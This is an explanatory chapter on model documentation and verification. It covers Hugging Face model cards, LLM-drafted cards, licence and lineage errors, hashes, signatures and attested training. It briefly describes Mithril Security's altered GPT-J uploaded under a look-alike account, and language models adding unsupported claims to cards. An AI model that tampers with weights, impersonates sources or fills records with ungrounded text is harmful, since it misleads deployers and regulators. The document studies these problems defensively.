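Hugging Face doesn't check what a model card contains before a developer publishes it, but it encourages good cards with templates and training materials. It also labels every model's README (the description file in its repository) "Model card". To find out whether this encouragement works, Bhat and colleagues assessed 132 documents using 22 yes-or-no questions based on Mitchell and colleagues' proposal. Fifty were cards for popular Hugging Face models, 24 were model cards on the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 came from companies, and 30 were ordinary GitHub READMEs that did not mention model cards.

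On average, the Hugging Face cards covered about as much as the ordinary READMEs, and only one of the 50 discussed bias or ethics. The GitHub authors who had chosen the model card format themselves covered more. They were probably already more motivated, so requiring everyone to use the format might not produce equally thorough cards.

Refusing any model with blank fields would invite vague entries. A requirement works best for entries that software can verify, such as a link to an existing base model or the name of a recognised licence. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, suggest a gentler measure: the platform checks for missing metadata, code examples or sections on limitations. Such a check would catch accidental omissions, but a developer who wants to withhold information could ignore it.

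### Blanks that tools can fill

The right remedy depends on the reason for the blank, as these examples show.

| Blank field | Likely reason | What would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed of the housing classifier | The software did not save it | Automatic logging, starting with the next version |
| Exact version of its base model | The company knew it but did not copy it | A tool that reads the project's files |
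| Miss rate for older second-language writers | Nobody ran the test | Test emails, tenants' ages and someone's time |
| Decision threshold of a text generator | It has none | A "not applicable" option |
| Training data of small-english-lm | The developer fears rivals or lawsuits | A customer's contract or a legal duty |

Tools that log facts or draft text would help small developers most, because they lack time and staff. Large companies have both, so the fields they leave blank on purpose will stay blank until withholding the information hurts them more than disclosing it. Better software can make a missing test easier to run, but developers will run it only if somebody wants the result.

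### Whether a better card brings more users

If good cards attracted users, developers would have a reason of their own to write them. Liang and colleagues tested this with the 42 cards. They chose models from 2021 or 2022 that were among the 5,000 most downloaded and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. They uploaded 26 of the new cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. As a control group, they randomly picked 92 models that met the same conditions and left their pages unchanged.

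A simple before-and-after comparison could mistake a general rise in downloads for an effect of the cards. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the treated group. Suppose a model with a new card goes from 1,000 downloads a week to 1,300, while a control model goes from 50,000 to 55,000. Dividing each figure by the model's own starting level gives a rise from 1 to 1.3 for the first and from 1 to 1.1 for the second. The estimated effect of the card is the difference between the two rises, or 20 percentage points. Liang and colleagues estimated this for whole groups with the equation

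```
Y = b0 + b1·T + b2·P + b3·T·P
```

where Y is a model's downloads relative to its starting level, T is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for the others, and P is 1 for the weeks after the upload and 0 for the weeks before. The control group changes by b2 and the treated group by b2 + b3, so b3 is the effect of the cards. This is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same proportion without them.

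| | Models given a card | Change in their downloads | Change in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% (95% interval: −1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Second batch | 16 | +29.0% (95% interval: 10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

The cards had no visible effect on downloads in the first batch but apparently a large one in the second. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is unconvincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and a holiday dip should have appeared in the control group too. With so few models, chance may explain much of the second result. The experiment gives some reason to think that cards can increase downloads, but it does not reliably show by how much.

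Even a reliable figure would be weak evidence of responsible use. Scripts that repeatedly download the same model add to the count, which also doesn't reflect how many people the model affects. A candid card should also drive some users away. For example, an office with many older second-language tenants might read that the classifier misses 60% of such tenants' urgent emails and pick another model. The card would have helped the office make that choice, but it would have reduced the developer's download count. A better experiment would give people a task and several models, and measure whether better cards led them to choose more suitable models.

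### What popular models document

Wu and colleagues looked for the same relationship on a much larger scale, in 66,909 Hugging Face models. They compared the 10% with the most downloads in the previous 30 days with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. In a random pair with one model from each group, the popular model would have the longer card about 65% of the time. Popular models also had more code examples and more links to papers and source code. The results were similar when they used likes instead of downloads.

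Wu and colleagues make no causal claim, and these correlations don't show which way any effect runs. A longer card may attract users, or a developer whose model has become popular may expand the card to answer users' questions. A large company's reputation and staff could also produce both popularity and a long card.

Popular and unpopular models differed very little in whether their metadata named a training dataset, declared a licence or included test results. Users seem to look for a model they can get running quickly, so developers who want more users have good reason to add a code example. The comparison shows no similar benefit to developers from filling in the fields that a regulator would search.

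The sample also leaves out most of the models on the site. Wu and colleagues dropped models under 300 megabytes and those with fewer than two likes, and the second filter removed 93% of the models that had passed the first. These filters would probably have excluded a small classifier for one housing office.

### Prompting developers while they work

Bhat and colleagues tried to make documentation part of the developer's ordinary work. Their tool, DocML, shows the sections of a model card in a panel beside the developer's notebook. It explains each section, links to good examples, and warns the developer about empty sections when she exports the card. Such prompts are known as nudges because they steer people without forcing them.

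The tool also links each section of the card to the code behind it, which software engineers call traceability. If the housing company changes how it cleans its emails, the developer can follow the link from that code to the paragraph on data cleaning and update it.

In the test, 16 data scientists, half of them with DocML, each received a notebook and an incomplete card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They spent about 20 minutes choosing a model and improving its documentation, then another 20 building a new model and updating the card.

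| | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| People who added material on ethics | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Contradictions corrected | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

The first row is encouraging, but the numbers are very small. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, random assignment would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. Because of a technical fault, one of the three had no access to the tool until the end of the second task. The second row is less encouraging, since people with DocML corrected no more errors than people without it. The tool did help most of them keep the notebook and the card consistent when they made changes.

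Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the study could not properly test the nudges, because they had just told both groups about model cards. A developer with a deadline and no researcher watching might close the panel.

### Logging during training

Software can fill in some fields automatically. If a developer uses ML Metadata, a store that records the steps of training and testing, Google's Model Card Toolkit can copy facts from it into the card's schema, and the developer writes the rest.

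Hugging Face's figures from 2022 suggest that such automation works for the facts it covers. Liang and colleagues found that a growing share of model cards had a section on environmental impact, which automatic tools usually wrote. Training sections were also becoming more common, while every other section they tracked was becoming less common.

Few developers appear to have adopted the toolkit, which Google released in 2020. When Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub, they found one repository that used it for real model cards, though companies may use it in private code that the search could not reach. The researchers suspect that the toolkit solves the easier part of the problem. It can report test results, but it gives little help with entries on intentions, concerns or ethics, which people have to write themselves.

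A log could supply the housing classifier's number of epochs, random seed and weight hash. The company could sign the log so that others could detect later changes. But no log would show that staff marked broken heating as urgent only in winter.

### Cards drafted by language models

Language models can draft the prose as well. Toma and colleagues built a system called MCGenie and tested it on their 48 models in four steps:

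1. They removed the existing card from each model's repository.
2. They gave the remaining files, and any research paper on the model, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
3. They told it to fill in a template, cite a source for every piece of information, and write "Insufficient information" where the files had no answer.
4. Two language models checked each subsection against the files, and a third settled disagreements.

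By this test, 26 of the 48 generated cards were entirely correct. The other 22 each had one to three faulty subsections, which together made up about 2% of all subsections in the study. No human verified these verdicts, and one of the two main judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was evaluating its own output.

About 60% of the errors were mismatches between the card and the source it cited. For example, the card for Whisper large-v3 cited OpenAI's paper and listed 80 frequency channels for dividing sound, but the model's configuration file lists 128. The paper describes earlier versions of Whisper, so the system had copied a correct figure for the wrong model. About 23% of the errors were guesses that no source supported. The rest involved sources that the judges could not find or confirm, in some cases only because the researchers had left the file out.

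The system also recovered facts that developers had left out of their own cards. Twenty of the original cards had nothing on how the developers prepared the training data, compared with seven of the generated ones. Most of what the system found came from research papers. When Toma and colleagues withheld the papers for the 26 models that had one, the system left the subsection on performance measures empty for 21 models and the subsection on training datasets empty for 17. Small developers' pages for fine-tuned models need the most help, but these developers rarely write papers about them, so the system would have the least information to draw on there.

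Two further projects measured how much language models leave out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, built a benchmark of 2,541 models and datasets. For each one they prepared a reference card from a paper, a GitHub page and a Hugging Face page, then had language models write a card from the paper alone. Completeness is the share of the reference card's filled fields that the new card also fills. Faithfulness is a score from 1 to 5, averaged over three language models acting as judges, for how well the text keeps to its sources. These are some of the results for model cards:

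| Language model | Completeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79% | 4.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 3.97 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22% | 4.32 |

The paper describes a trade-off between filling in more fields and keeping close to the sources, though Qwen led on both. Both need to be measured. GPT-5 Mini kept fairly close to its sources but left most of the fields empty, and a completeness score alone would not be enough because it measures only whether a field is filled. All three models date from 2025. Newer ones would probably miss less, but they cannot extract facts that are not in the sources.

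*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, presents a system for filling the remaining fields. The system first uses a language model to query the paper and the Hugging Face page for up to ten rounds per field, refining each query based on the last answer. If a field is still empty, the system finds well-documented models with similar tags and writes an entry based on their cards. It may borrow intended uses and limitations this way, but not facts such as the developer's name.

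Human and automated judges disagreed about the results. This table gives average scores out of 5 for model cards that human annotators prepared and those that AdaQE-CG generated.

| Judge | Prepared by annotators | Generated by AdaQE-CG |
|---|---|---|
| First group of three students | 3.98 | 3.74 |
| Second group of three students | 3.50 | 3.32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.33 | 4.46 |

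The second group of students rated the annotators' dataset cards almost a full point higher than the generated ones, while both language models preferred the generated cards. The students rated only a sample of the cards, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about any accuracy figure based only on automated judges, including MCGenie's 26 out of 48.

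### Whether generated text adds knowledge

The main worry about these systems is that they can fill a field with fluent text that adds no information. Suppose AdaQE-CG finds no limitations listed for the housing classifier. Several cards for other email classifiers list problems with long messages, so it writes that the housing classifier may also have problems with them. This is plausible but untested, and the classifier's real fault is with short messages containing "no". A regulator who searches for blank limitations fields to decide which models to test first will now miss this one.

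Toma and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they asked a language model to rearrange existing cards without adding anything. It added unsupported content or misread the original in 147 of 1,440 subsections, most often in those on intended users and ethical considerations. It tended to add groups such as researchers, businesses and educators to the list of users, whether or not the developer had mentioned them. In ten of the cards, it filled the ethics section with the template's instructions.

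Having several language models write the same entry is not a reliable safeguard, because their drafts can agree even when the sources contain too little information to support them. For the *MetaGAI* reference cards, three models independently drafted every field. The drafts were especially similar on ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained so little on the subject that all three models produced much the same placeholder text.

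The best way to address this worry is to tie each statement to its source. *MetaGAI* required its drafting models to give a word-for-word quotation for every entry, along with its origin and a confidence level. A simple program can check that the quotation appears in the source, and a person can then judge whether it supports the entry. Citations don't prevent mistakes, as MCGenie's errors show, but the one in the Whisper card gave readers a place to start checking the figure.

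A well-sourced entry contains only what a determined reader could have found in the paper. But a regulator searching a million records is unlikely to find a fact on page 14 of a PDF, and moving it into a field makes it usable. The entry is only as trustworthy as its source. If the developer exaggerated in the paper, the card will repeat the exaggeration even if it cites the paper correctly.

This reply doesn't cover entries borrowed from other models' cards. Their sources are real but concern a different model, so citing them would make a guess look like evidence. It is more useful to turn such text into a question for the developer. If similar classifiers have trouble with long messages, the tool can ask the housing company whether it has tested long messages, and leave the field blank until someone answers. The company may need only a minute to reply, and the regulator would learn more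 even from "not tested" than from a borrowed warning.

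## When records are wrong, and how they can be checked

A wrong entry can do more harm than a blank one, because nothing in the record suggests looking further. A record is consistent if it agrees with itself, with other documents and with the model it describes, so it can fail in four ways:

| What disagrees | Example for the housing classifier |
|---|---|
| Two parts of one record | The licence field reads Apache 2.0, but the card's text forbids commercial use |
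| Two documents | The card gives three training epochs and the training code gives five |
| A model and its base model | The classifier is under Apache 2.0, but the licence of small-english-lm forbids commercial use |
| A record and the model itself | The card still gives version 1's miss rate after the office has installed version 2 |

### Documented cases of each kind

Google's XTREME dataset had an inconsistent record on Hugging Face. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets on the site in July 2024. XTREME's metadata listed six licences, but the licence section of its card contained only "More Information Needed". Neither a program reading the metadata nor a person reading the card could work out which licence covered which part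 of the data. More than 1,100 models named XTREME as training data.

More often, the text of a card contains a fact that the metadata lacks. Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024), in *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, read the cards of 389 of the most downloaded models in early 2023. They found some information about training data in 226 (58%), but only 143 of those also used the dataset field. A filter on that field would have missed the other 83.

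Two documents can conflict over a licence. The model clip-italian is under GPL-3.0, which generally requires anyone who distributes a work derived from it to use the same licence. Salesforce's software library CodeRL uses the model but is under the much more permissive BSD-3 licence. Pepe and colleagues counted 707 combinations of a model under a restrictive licence and a software project under a permissive one. They call these potential violations, since courts in different countries may disagree about when software that loads a model counts as a derived work. Documents can also conflict because they describe different versions of a model. Whisper, for example, is listed with both 80 and 128 frequency channels.

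A licence error in one model's metadata could have spread to many others. In the data that Stalnaker and colleagues collected, 2,363 models named the same compressed version of Meta's Llama 3 8B as their base. The compressed version's metadata listed the Llama 2 licence, although Meta had released Llama 3 under a new one. Any developer who copied the licence from that metadata would have repeated the error.

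A record can also describe the wrong model. The card for Meta's OPT-125M, which has 125 million weights, warned about bias in OPT-175B, a model 1,400 times as large. The warning may well apply to both, but it is not a finding about the smaller model. In 2023 the company Mithril Security showed that someone could create such a mismatch deliberately. It altered the open model GPT-J-6B to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name that differed by one letter from that of the original developer, EleutherAI.

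### How metadata changes along family trees

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of models, each a parent and a model derived from it. The licences differed in 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000.

A model can carry a different licence from the model it was built on without violating the original licence. For example, a developer can usually build on a model under the permissive MIT licence and release the result under Apache 2.0, as long as the original notices stay in place. But the changes had a clear direction. When the researchers ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran forwards, 84% did. If changes between each pair of licences had been equally common in both directions, only about half would have run forwards in any order.

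Licences with conditions on use, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, were mostly near the start of this order. Gemma's licence came first, and developers who changed it most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT. Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, and they prohibit certain uses that Apache 2.0 and MIT allow. A company that filters for Apache 2.0 may therefore find models whose developers had no right to offer them under that licence.

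Languages need a different measure because a model can list several. Laufer and colleagues divided the number of languages that parent and child share by the number that either lists, and subtracted the result from one. If the parent lists English, French and German and the child lists only English, they share one language out of three, so the change is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Children tended to list fewer languages than their parents, and the lists shifted strongly towards English. A shorter list may be accurate, because fine-tuning on English can weaken a model's French, or the developer may just not have tested the other languages.

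The dataset field usually changes because a developer who fine-tunes a model tends to list the new data and leave the base model's data to the base model's record. This is reasonable if the new record links correctly to the base model's record. If the link is missing or wrong, the new record appears to list all the training data when it lists only the fine-tuning data.

Warnings about bias can disappear in the same way. Pepe and colleagues found a description of possible bias in only 72 of their 389 cards. One of these cards describes a model that rates text as positive or negative. When the sentence "This film was filmed in" ended with "France", the model put the probability that the text was positive at 0.89. When it ended with "Afghanistan", the probability was 0.08. A developer who fine-tunes this model to sort complaints should copy the warning into the new model's card, or test whether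 the bias remains. But Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and that about 30% of derived models' cards contain phrases such as "automatically generated".

In the same study, two models with the same parent usually had metadata more similar to each other's than to the parent's. Developers who fine-tune the same model may be using the same tools, which would write the same entries. All these results cover only the family links that developers declared.

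### What each check can prove

This table lists six kinds of check, roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column gives a false or misleading record that would still pass each check.

| Check | What a pass proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Validation rules | The entry has the right form and refers to something that exists | It names a real base model, but the wrong one |
| Comparison across sources | The documents agree | The card repeats an exaggeration from the paper |
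| Rerunning an evaluation | This model gets about this score on this test | Someone altered the model in a way the test does not cover |
| Inferring lineage | The two models very probably share an origin | The record reverses parent and child |
| Hash and signature | The holder of this key made this statement about this file, and both are unchanged | The statement was false when the developer signed it |
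| Attested training run | This code, given these data and settings, produced these weights | The developer had no right to use the data |

Weaker checks are still needed when a stronger one is available. Attestation of a training run, for instance, provides no evidence that the licence field is correct.

### Validation rules and comparisons

A platform can run simple validation rules whenever a developer saves a record. Stalnaker and colleagues found many errors that such rules would have caught:

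| Problem in the metadata | Cases | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A model names itself as its base model | 675 | No model can be its own ancestor |
| The dataset field names a model | 1,416 | The entry must be a dataset, or the developer must explain it |
| The base model's name matches no known model | 2,501 | Ask for a link or a hash |
| The dataset's name matches no public dataset | 34,159 | Ask whether the dataset is private or hosted elsewhere |
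| The base model's name lacks its owner | 16,477 | Require the full name or a permanent identifier |

The last problem matters because model names are not unique. In July 2024, 39 other models shared a short name with the well-known roberta-base. Full names can also go out of date. The researchers found 596 models whose name or owner had changed. Hugging Face gives every model a permanent identifier, but they saw no developer use one to refer to a base model.

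A rule should prompt for an explanation when there may be a good one. The housing company's dataset is private, so its name will never match a public dataset. The 1,416 developers who named a model in the dataset field may have trained on text generated by that model, which is worth recording properly.

A platform can catch other errors by using software to extract the licence, datasets and base model from a card's text, the paper and the code, and to flag any that differ from the metadata. Stalnaker and colleagues estimated that using a language model to extract licence information from all the cards in their study would cost between $7,000 and $22,800. A query of the family tree could list every model whose licence differs from its parent's, or whose card omits a bias that its parent's card warns of. A person would then have to decide which differences are errors.

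Agreement between two documents is good evidence only if their authors got the information independently. The warning about OPT-175B would match the larger model's documentation even though it is in the wrong card.

### Rerunning evaluations

An auditor who reruns version 1 of the housing classifier on its original test emails, at the same threshold, should again count 90 misses among the 800 urgent ones, or very nearly, because the classifier's answers are not random. With 800 new urgent emails of the same kind, chance alone could plausibly produce about 65 to 115 misses. If the auditor counts 150, the published figure may be false, the new emails may be harder, or the office may be running a different version. Comparing the hash of the weights with the one in the record would show whether the version is different.

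The developer can also pay or ask someone else to run the test. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Hugging Face tool that lets a developer send a model to a trusted certifier, who measures its performance and signs the result. This works only for facts the certifier can measure, so the certifier can't confirm the age range of the tenants in a private dataset without seeing the data.

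Rerunning a benchmark also checks only the behaviour that the benchmark tests. On a benchmark of toxic text, the accuracy of Mithril's altered model was within about 0.1 percentage points of the original's, so anyone who checked the record against that benchmark would have accepted the model. To detect the change, they would have needed to ask the model about the Moon landing or compare its weights with those of EleutherAI's original.

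### Finding an undisclosed base model

In March 2026 the company behind the coding tool Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. A user soon noticed an internal identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi, and one of its founders said the company should have mentioned this from the beginning. Moonshot described the use as part of an authorised commercial partnership, so the problem was the lack of disclosure. A customer that had to avoid Chinese models, or a regulator tracing a fault in Kimi, could not have learned from the announcement that Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

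That discovery depended on a leaked name. Investigators who have both models' weights can check directly whether the models are related. Pal and colleagues define this task as deciding whether one model's weights were a source of another's. Training starts from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models do not match, even if the models have the same design and learned from the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, for example from 0.500 to 0.502. If millions of weights in two models nearly match, one almost certainly descends from the other, or both descend from a third.

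The comparison doesn't show which model came first, so the investigator needs dated evidence to establish that, such as a release date or an old hash. A developer can also disguise the relationship by reordering a model's internal units, which changes the order of the weights without changing the model's answers. The investigator then has to match up the units before comparing the weights. The method fails if the developer trained a new model on the old one's answers, because the new weights have no direct connection to the old ones.

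Unusual mistakes are the best evidence of a hosted model's origin. In 2024 a student team released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. The Chinese developers of a similar model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, showed that Llama3-V could read ancient characters from a collection of bamboo strips. They had prepared the training data for this task themselves and had not published it. The two models also made the same errors. The students withdrew their model and apologised.

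The regulator could look for shared mistakes among descendants of small-english-lm. Suppose two models each misjudge 40 of the same 200 short messages. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about eight (40 × 40 ÷ 200), so an overlap of 35 would be suspicious. But some messages are hard for every model, so the regulator should also compare the 35 with the overlap between models known to be unrelated, which might be 20. Even a very high overlap could come from shared training data rather than a shared base model.

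A model's behaviour is weaker evidence of which data it was trained on. In a membership inference test, an investigator tries to tell from a model's answers whether it was trained on a particular item. Duddu and colleagues consider such tests too unreliable for auditing.

### Hashes, signatures and public logs

The checks so far examine a record after someone has published it. With hashes and signatures, a developer can produce evidence in advance. The hash of the weight file ties the record to that exact file, and a digital signature ties it to the company:

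1. The company creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other.
2. Its software hashes the record and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash.
3. A reader hashes the record again and checks the signature with the public key.
4. If anyone has changed even one character, the check fails.

A valid signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it, but not that the statement is true. If the company signs a record with a miss rate of 5% when it measured 11%, the signature is still valid. However, the company can't then plausibly claim that somebody else wrote or edited the false figure, unless someone stole its private key.

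*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes several existing tools for this work. The Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing project signs model files but does not track their lineage. The in-toto framework collects signed statements about each step in making a product, so that a buyer can check whether the expected people carried out the expected steps in the right order. Sigstore issues signing credentials and keeps a public log of signatures.

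A developer can't quietly replace an old record in the log, because the operator can add records but can't change earlier ones without leaving evidence. The software hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, is left. Changing any old record would change the root. To prove that a given record is among a million in the log, the operator has to supply only about 20 other hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. If a customer and a regulator compare roots and they match, they know the company has shown them the same history.

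### Attesting the training run

A developer can sign a false account of how it trained a model. Attestation addresses this by using an outside platform or secure hardware to verify the training run, instead of relying on the developer's word.

AIBoMGen is a prototype training platform from Ghent University, presented by Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*. The platform does the training itself and writes the record as it goes:

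1. The developer uploads the dataset, the model to train and the settings, but can't run any code on the platform.
2. A worker program trains the model in an isolated environment and logs the settings, software and hardware.
3. The worker hashes the inputs and outputs, including the dataset, the starting model, the trained model and the test results.
4. It lists these hashes in an in-toto statement and signs the statement with the platform's key.
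5. It creates and signs an AI bill of materials in CycloneDX format that refers to the statement.
6. A buyer or auditor checks both signatures, hashes the files again and compares the results.

Creating the AI bill of materials took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted five epochs or 100. That was about 3% of the total time for the shortest runs, which took 13.5 seconds, and less than 0.2% for the longest, which took almost four minutes.

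The buyer has to trust whoever runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it. The restriction on code is also severe, since the prototype handles only classification and regression (predicting a number) on tables and images. The housing company could not have used it to train a model on emails.

Laminator, the system of Duddu and colleagues, relies on hardware instead. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of the computer can't read or change, even if its owner wants to. The processor can also sign a statement about which program is running there. Its key has a certificate from the manufacturer. A training run works like this:

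1. The developer loads the training program into the enclave, and the processor hashes the program and its software libraries.
2. The program hashes the training data as it reads them, so nobody can swap the data between the check and the training.
3. It trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
4. It puts the hashes of the data, the model's design, the settings and the weights into one statement.
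5. The processor signs a report that contains a hash of this statement and the hash of the program.
6. A verifier checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer and that the program is on a list of approved ones.

The list matters because the hardware can verify only which program ran. Someone still has to read the program and confirm that it trains on the data it hashes.

Separate programs produce statements about the dataset, the test results and individual answers, and matching hashes link these statements. For the housing classifier, one statement could give the share of training emails from tenants over 65. A second would show that this dataset produced these weights, a third that the weights miss 11% of urgent emails in a named test, and a fourth that they marked a particular tenant's email "not urgent". If the office denied having used the tested version on her email, the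 tenant could present the linked statements as evidence.

Attestation added proportionally little time to training but much more to single answers. When Duddu and colleagues trained six small models, it added at most 0.32% to the training time, and 0.01% or less for the four that took longest. It added between 40% and 3,955% to the time needed for one answer. The percentage was highest for a model that took only 0.75 milliseconds to answer, while attestation took about 29 milliseconds. The program can also attest a signing key once and use it for every answer, which cut the added time for that model to 0.88 milliseconds.

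These percentages compare attested training with the same training inside an enclave, so they exclude any overhead from the enclave itself. Spoczynski and colleagues cite earlier tests in which running models such as Llama 2 in Intel's secure hardware added less than 10% overhead.

Atlas, their own system at Intel Labs (unrelated to the *AI Transparency Atlas*), extends the record from a single run to a model's whole history. Before each stage, such as preparing data or fine-tuning, the computing provider's software hashes the inputs and checks the results against the hashes their producers registered. The stage then runs in secure hardware, and the software signs a record of the inputs, operations and outputs. Each new record contains the hash of every input's own record, so a verifier can trace a finished model back through fine-tuning and the base model to the data. The records go into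 a public log of the kind described above.

If every developer had used Atlas, the regulator could trace repairs-router through housing-triage to small-english-lm without relying on anyone's base model field. If the developer of small-english-lm had not used it, the verified history would start with a file of unknown origin.

| System | Whom the verifier has to trust | Test | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
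| AIBoMGen | The platform's operator | Training runs of 13 seconds to four minutes | 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per run |
| Laminator | The chip maker and whoever approved the program | Six small models on an ordinary processor | At most 0.32% for training; 40% to 3,955% for one answer |
| Atlas | The chip maker and the operators of the log and the verification service | Fine-tuning of two kinds of language model | Under 8% for training, in preliminary tests |

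The tests are not comparable enough to rank the systems. None involved training a frontier model, which uses thousands of specialised chips. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge gaps in attestation for such chips, though newer ones, including Nvidia's H100, can run protected computations. Researchers have also extracted attestation keys from the secure hardware in Intel processors, and a developer with such a key could forge statements about runs that never took place.

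Even a perfect attestation shows which data went into training, but not whether they were lawful, accurate or safe. AIBoMGen rejects malformed datasets, but Vandendriessche and colleagues say that it would accept a well-formed one that someone had poisoned (altered to make the model misbehave). According to Duddu and colleagues, attestation can also confirm that a developer used a privacy-protecting training method, but not that the code for it was free of bugs.

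A developer could also train 20 models and publish the attestation only for the one that did best on the test. Every statement in it would be true, but readers would get too favourable an impression of the model. To prevent this, the platform could log all 20 runs before the developer saw the results.

### Cost, secrecy and models already released

The measured overheads of attestation are small, and hashing takes little time even for large models. At the slowest rate that Duddu and colleagues recorded for training data, about 100 megabytes in 1.1 seconds, one machine would need about a day to hash two trillion tokens of text (roughly eight terabytes). Training the seven-billion-parameter model in the earlier example on that text would take 59,000 chip-hours. The main difficulty is moving to a platform or program that outsiders have approved, since developers often write their own training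 code and change it weekly. A sensible compromise is for every developer to hash and sign its records, which costs almost nothing, and to require attestation only for models whose failure could do serious harm.

Companies may also fear that verifiable records will expose their data or weights. Publishing a hash avoids most of this problem, because nobody can reconstruct a dataset from 64 characters. But if a company published a separate hash for every email in its training data, anyone who guessed the exact words of a short email could check whether it was included. Adding a secret random string to each email before hashing it prevents this.

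Laminator can also attest a fact about private data, such as the tenants' age distribution, without revealing the data, but only if somebody thought to measure that fact. If a regulator later asks how many training emails contained the word "no", the company can measure this then, provided that it kept the data, and use the dataset's hash to prove that the data hasn't changed. Cryptographers have developed proofs that do not depend on secure hardware, but these are still slow. Duddu and colleagues cite one that took 72 seconds per epoch for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, on about 262,000 records.

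Attestation can't verify how the millions of models that developers have already released were trained. The housing company can sign its old training logs today, but the signature proves only that the company vouches for them now. Retraining the model in an enclave would produce a new model, probably with slightly different weights, and wouldn't provide evidence about the old one. Laminator's test program accepts any finished weights, so the company could still attest the miss rate of a model it trained years ago. Investigators can also compare the model's weights with those of possible base models. The record should label the training history as unattested and give the date and method of each later check.

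Pal and colleagues note that AICert, a certification system from Mithril Security, is voluntary, and a developer with something to hide would not volunteer. As long as few developers attest their training, a regulator can conclude almost nothing from a missing attestation.

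## What auditors and deployers can do with the records

Few developers will attest their training runs soon, so auditors and deployers mostly have to work with records that are incomplete and only partly checked. The usefulness of these records depends on the task. This table lists five common tasks and the questions each would raise about the housing classifier.

| Task | Question | Fields needed |
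|---|---|---|
| Internal audit before release | Is this version fit to release? | Intended use, training data, results by group, known limits |
| Choosing a model | Will it work on our emails, with our staff? | Intended use, licence, error rates with their threshold and test conditions |
| Monitoring in use | Does it still perform as it did in the tests? | Threshold, original miss rate, make-up of the test set, a log of use |
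| Investigation after an incident | Why did nobody read this email in time? | Threshold on that day, the email's score, who read it and when, lineage |
| External audit | Are the company's claims true, and what has it missed? | Full test conditions, results for each email, a list of what the company is withholding |

All five tasks also need the exact version of the model.

### Internal audit before release

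Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure for auditing an AI system inside the company that is building it. The nine authors include Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who had led the proposals for model cards and datasheets. Their audit has five stages:

1. Scoping. The auditors compare the intended use with the company's principles and ask whom the system could harm.
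2. Mapping. They find out who is building the system and whom it will affect, and start a list of ways it could fail.
3. Collecting documents. They gather the model card, the datasheets and the design documents, and note which are missing.
4. Testing. They test the system, giving priority to failures that are likely or severe.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's principles and write a report with a plan for fixing the problems. The company then decides whether to release the system.

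Auditors collect the documents before they test because the documents help them decide what to test. If a document doesn't exist, auditors can write it themselves or make the development team write it.

In the housing company's case, the card reports that version 1 missed 12 of 20 urgent emails from older second-language writers. That miss rate is severe, but 20 emails are too few to measure it well. The auditors could collect 100 more urgent emails from such tenants and run the classifier on them. If it missed 55, the true rate would plausibly be between 45% and 64%, and the company could no longer attribute the result to a small sample. It could then lower the threshold, retrain the model or delay the release.

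Internal auditors can see nearly everything, including training data that the company could never publish. But as Raji and colleagues acknowledge, internal auditors share an interest with the company. The company can also overrule them or keep their report private.

### Choosing a model: a worked example

A deployer choosing a model usually has only the published record. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Platforms can recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints, so they need classifiers mainly for new images. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls OpenAI's card the first for any classifier of this kind. ROOST makes free safety software and has connected the classifier to its review tool, so it has an interest in the launch.

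OpenAI provides the classifier free to organisations it approves. These organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US body that receives such reports. A site therefore has to work out how many images its reviewers would see and how many would be false alarms.

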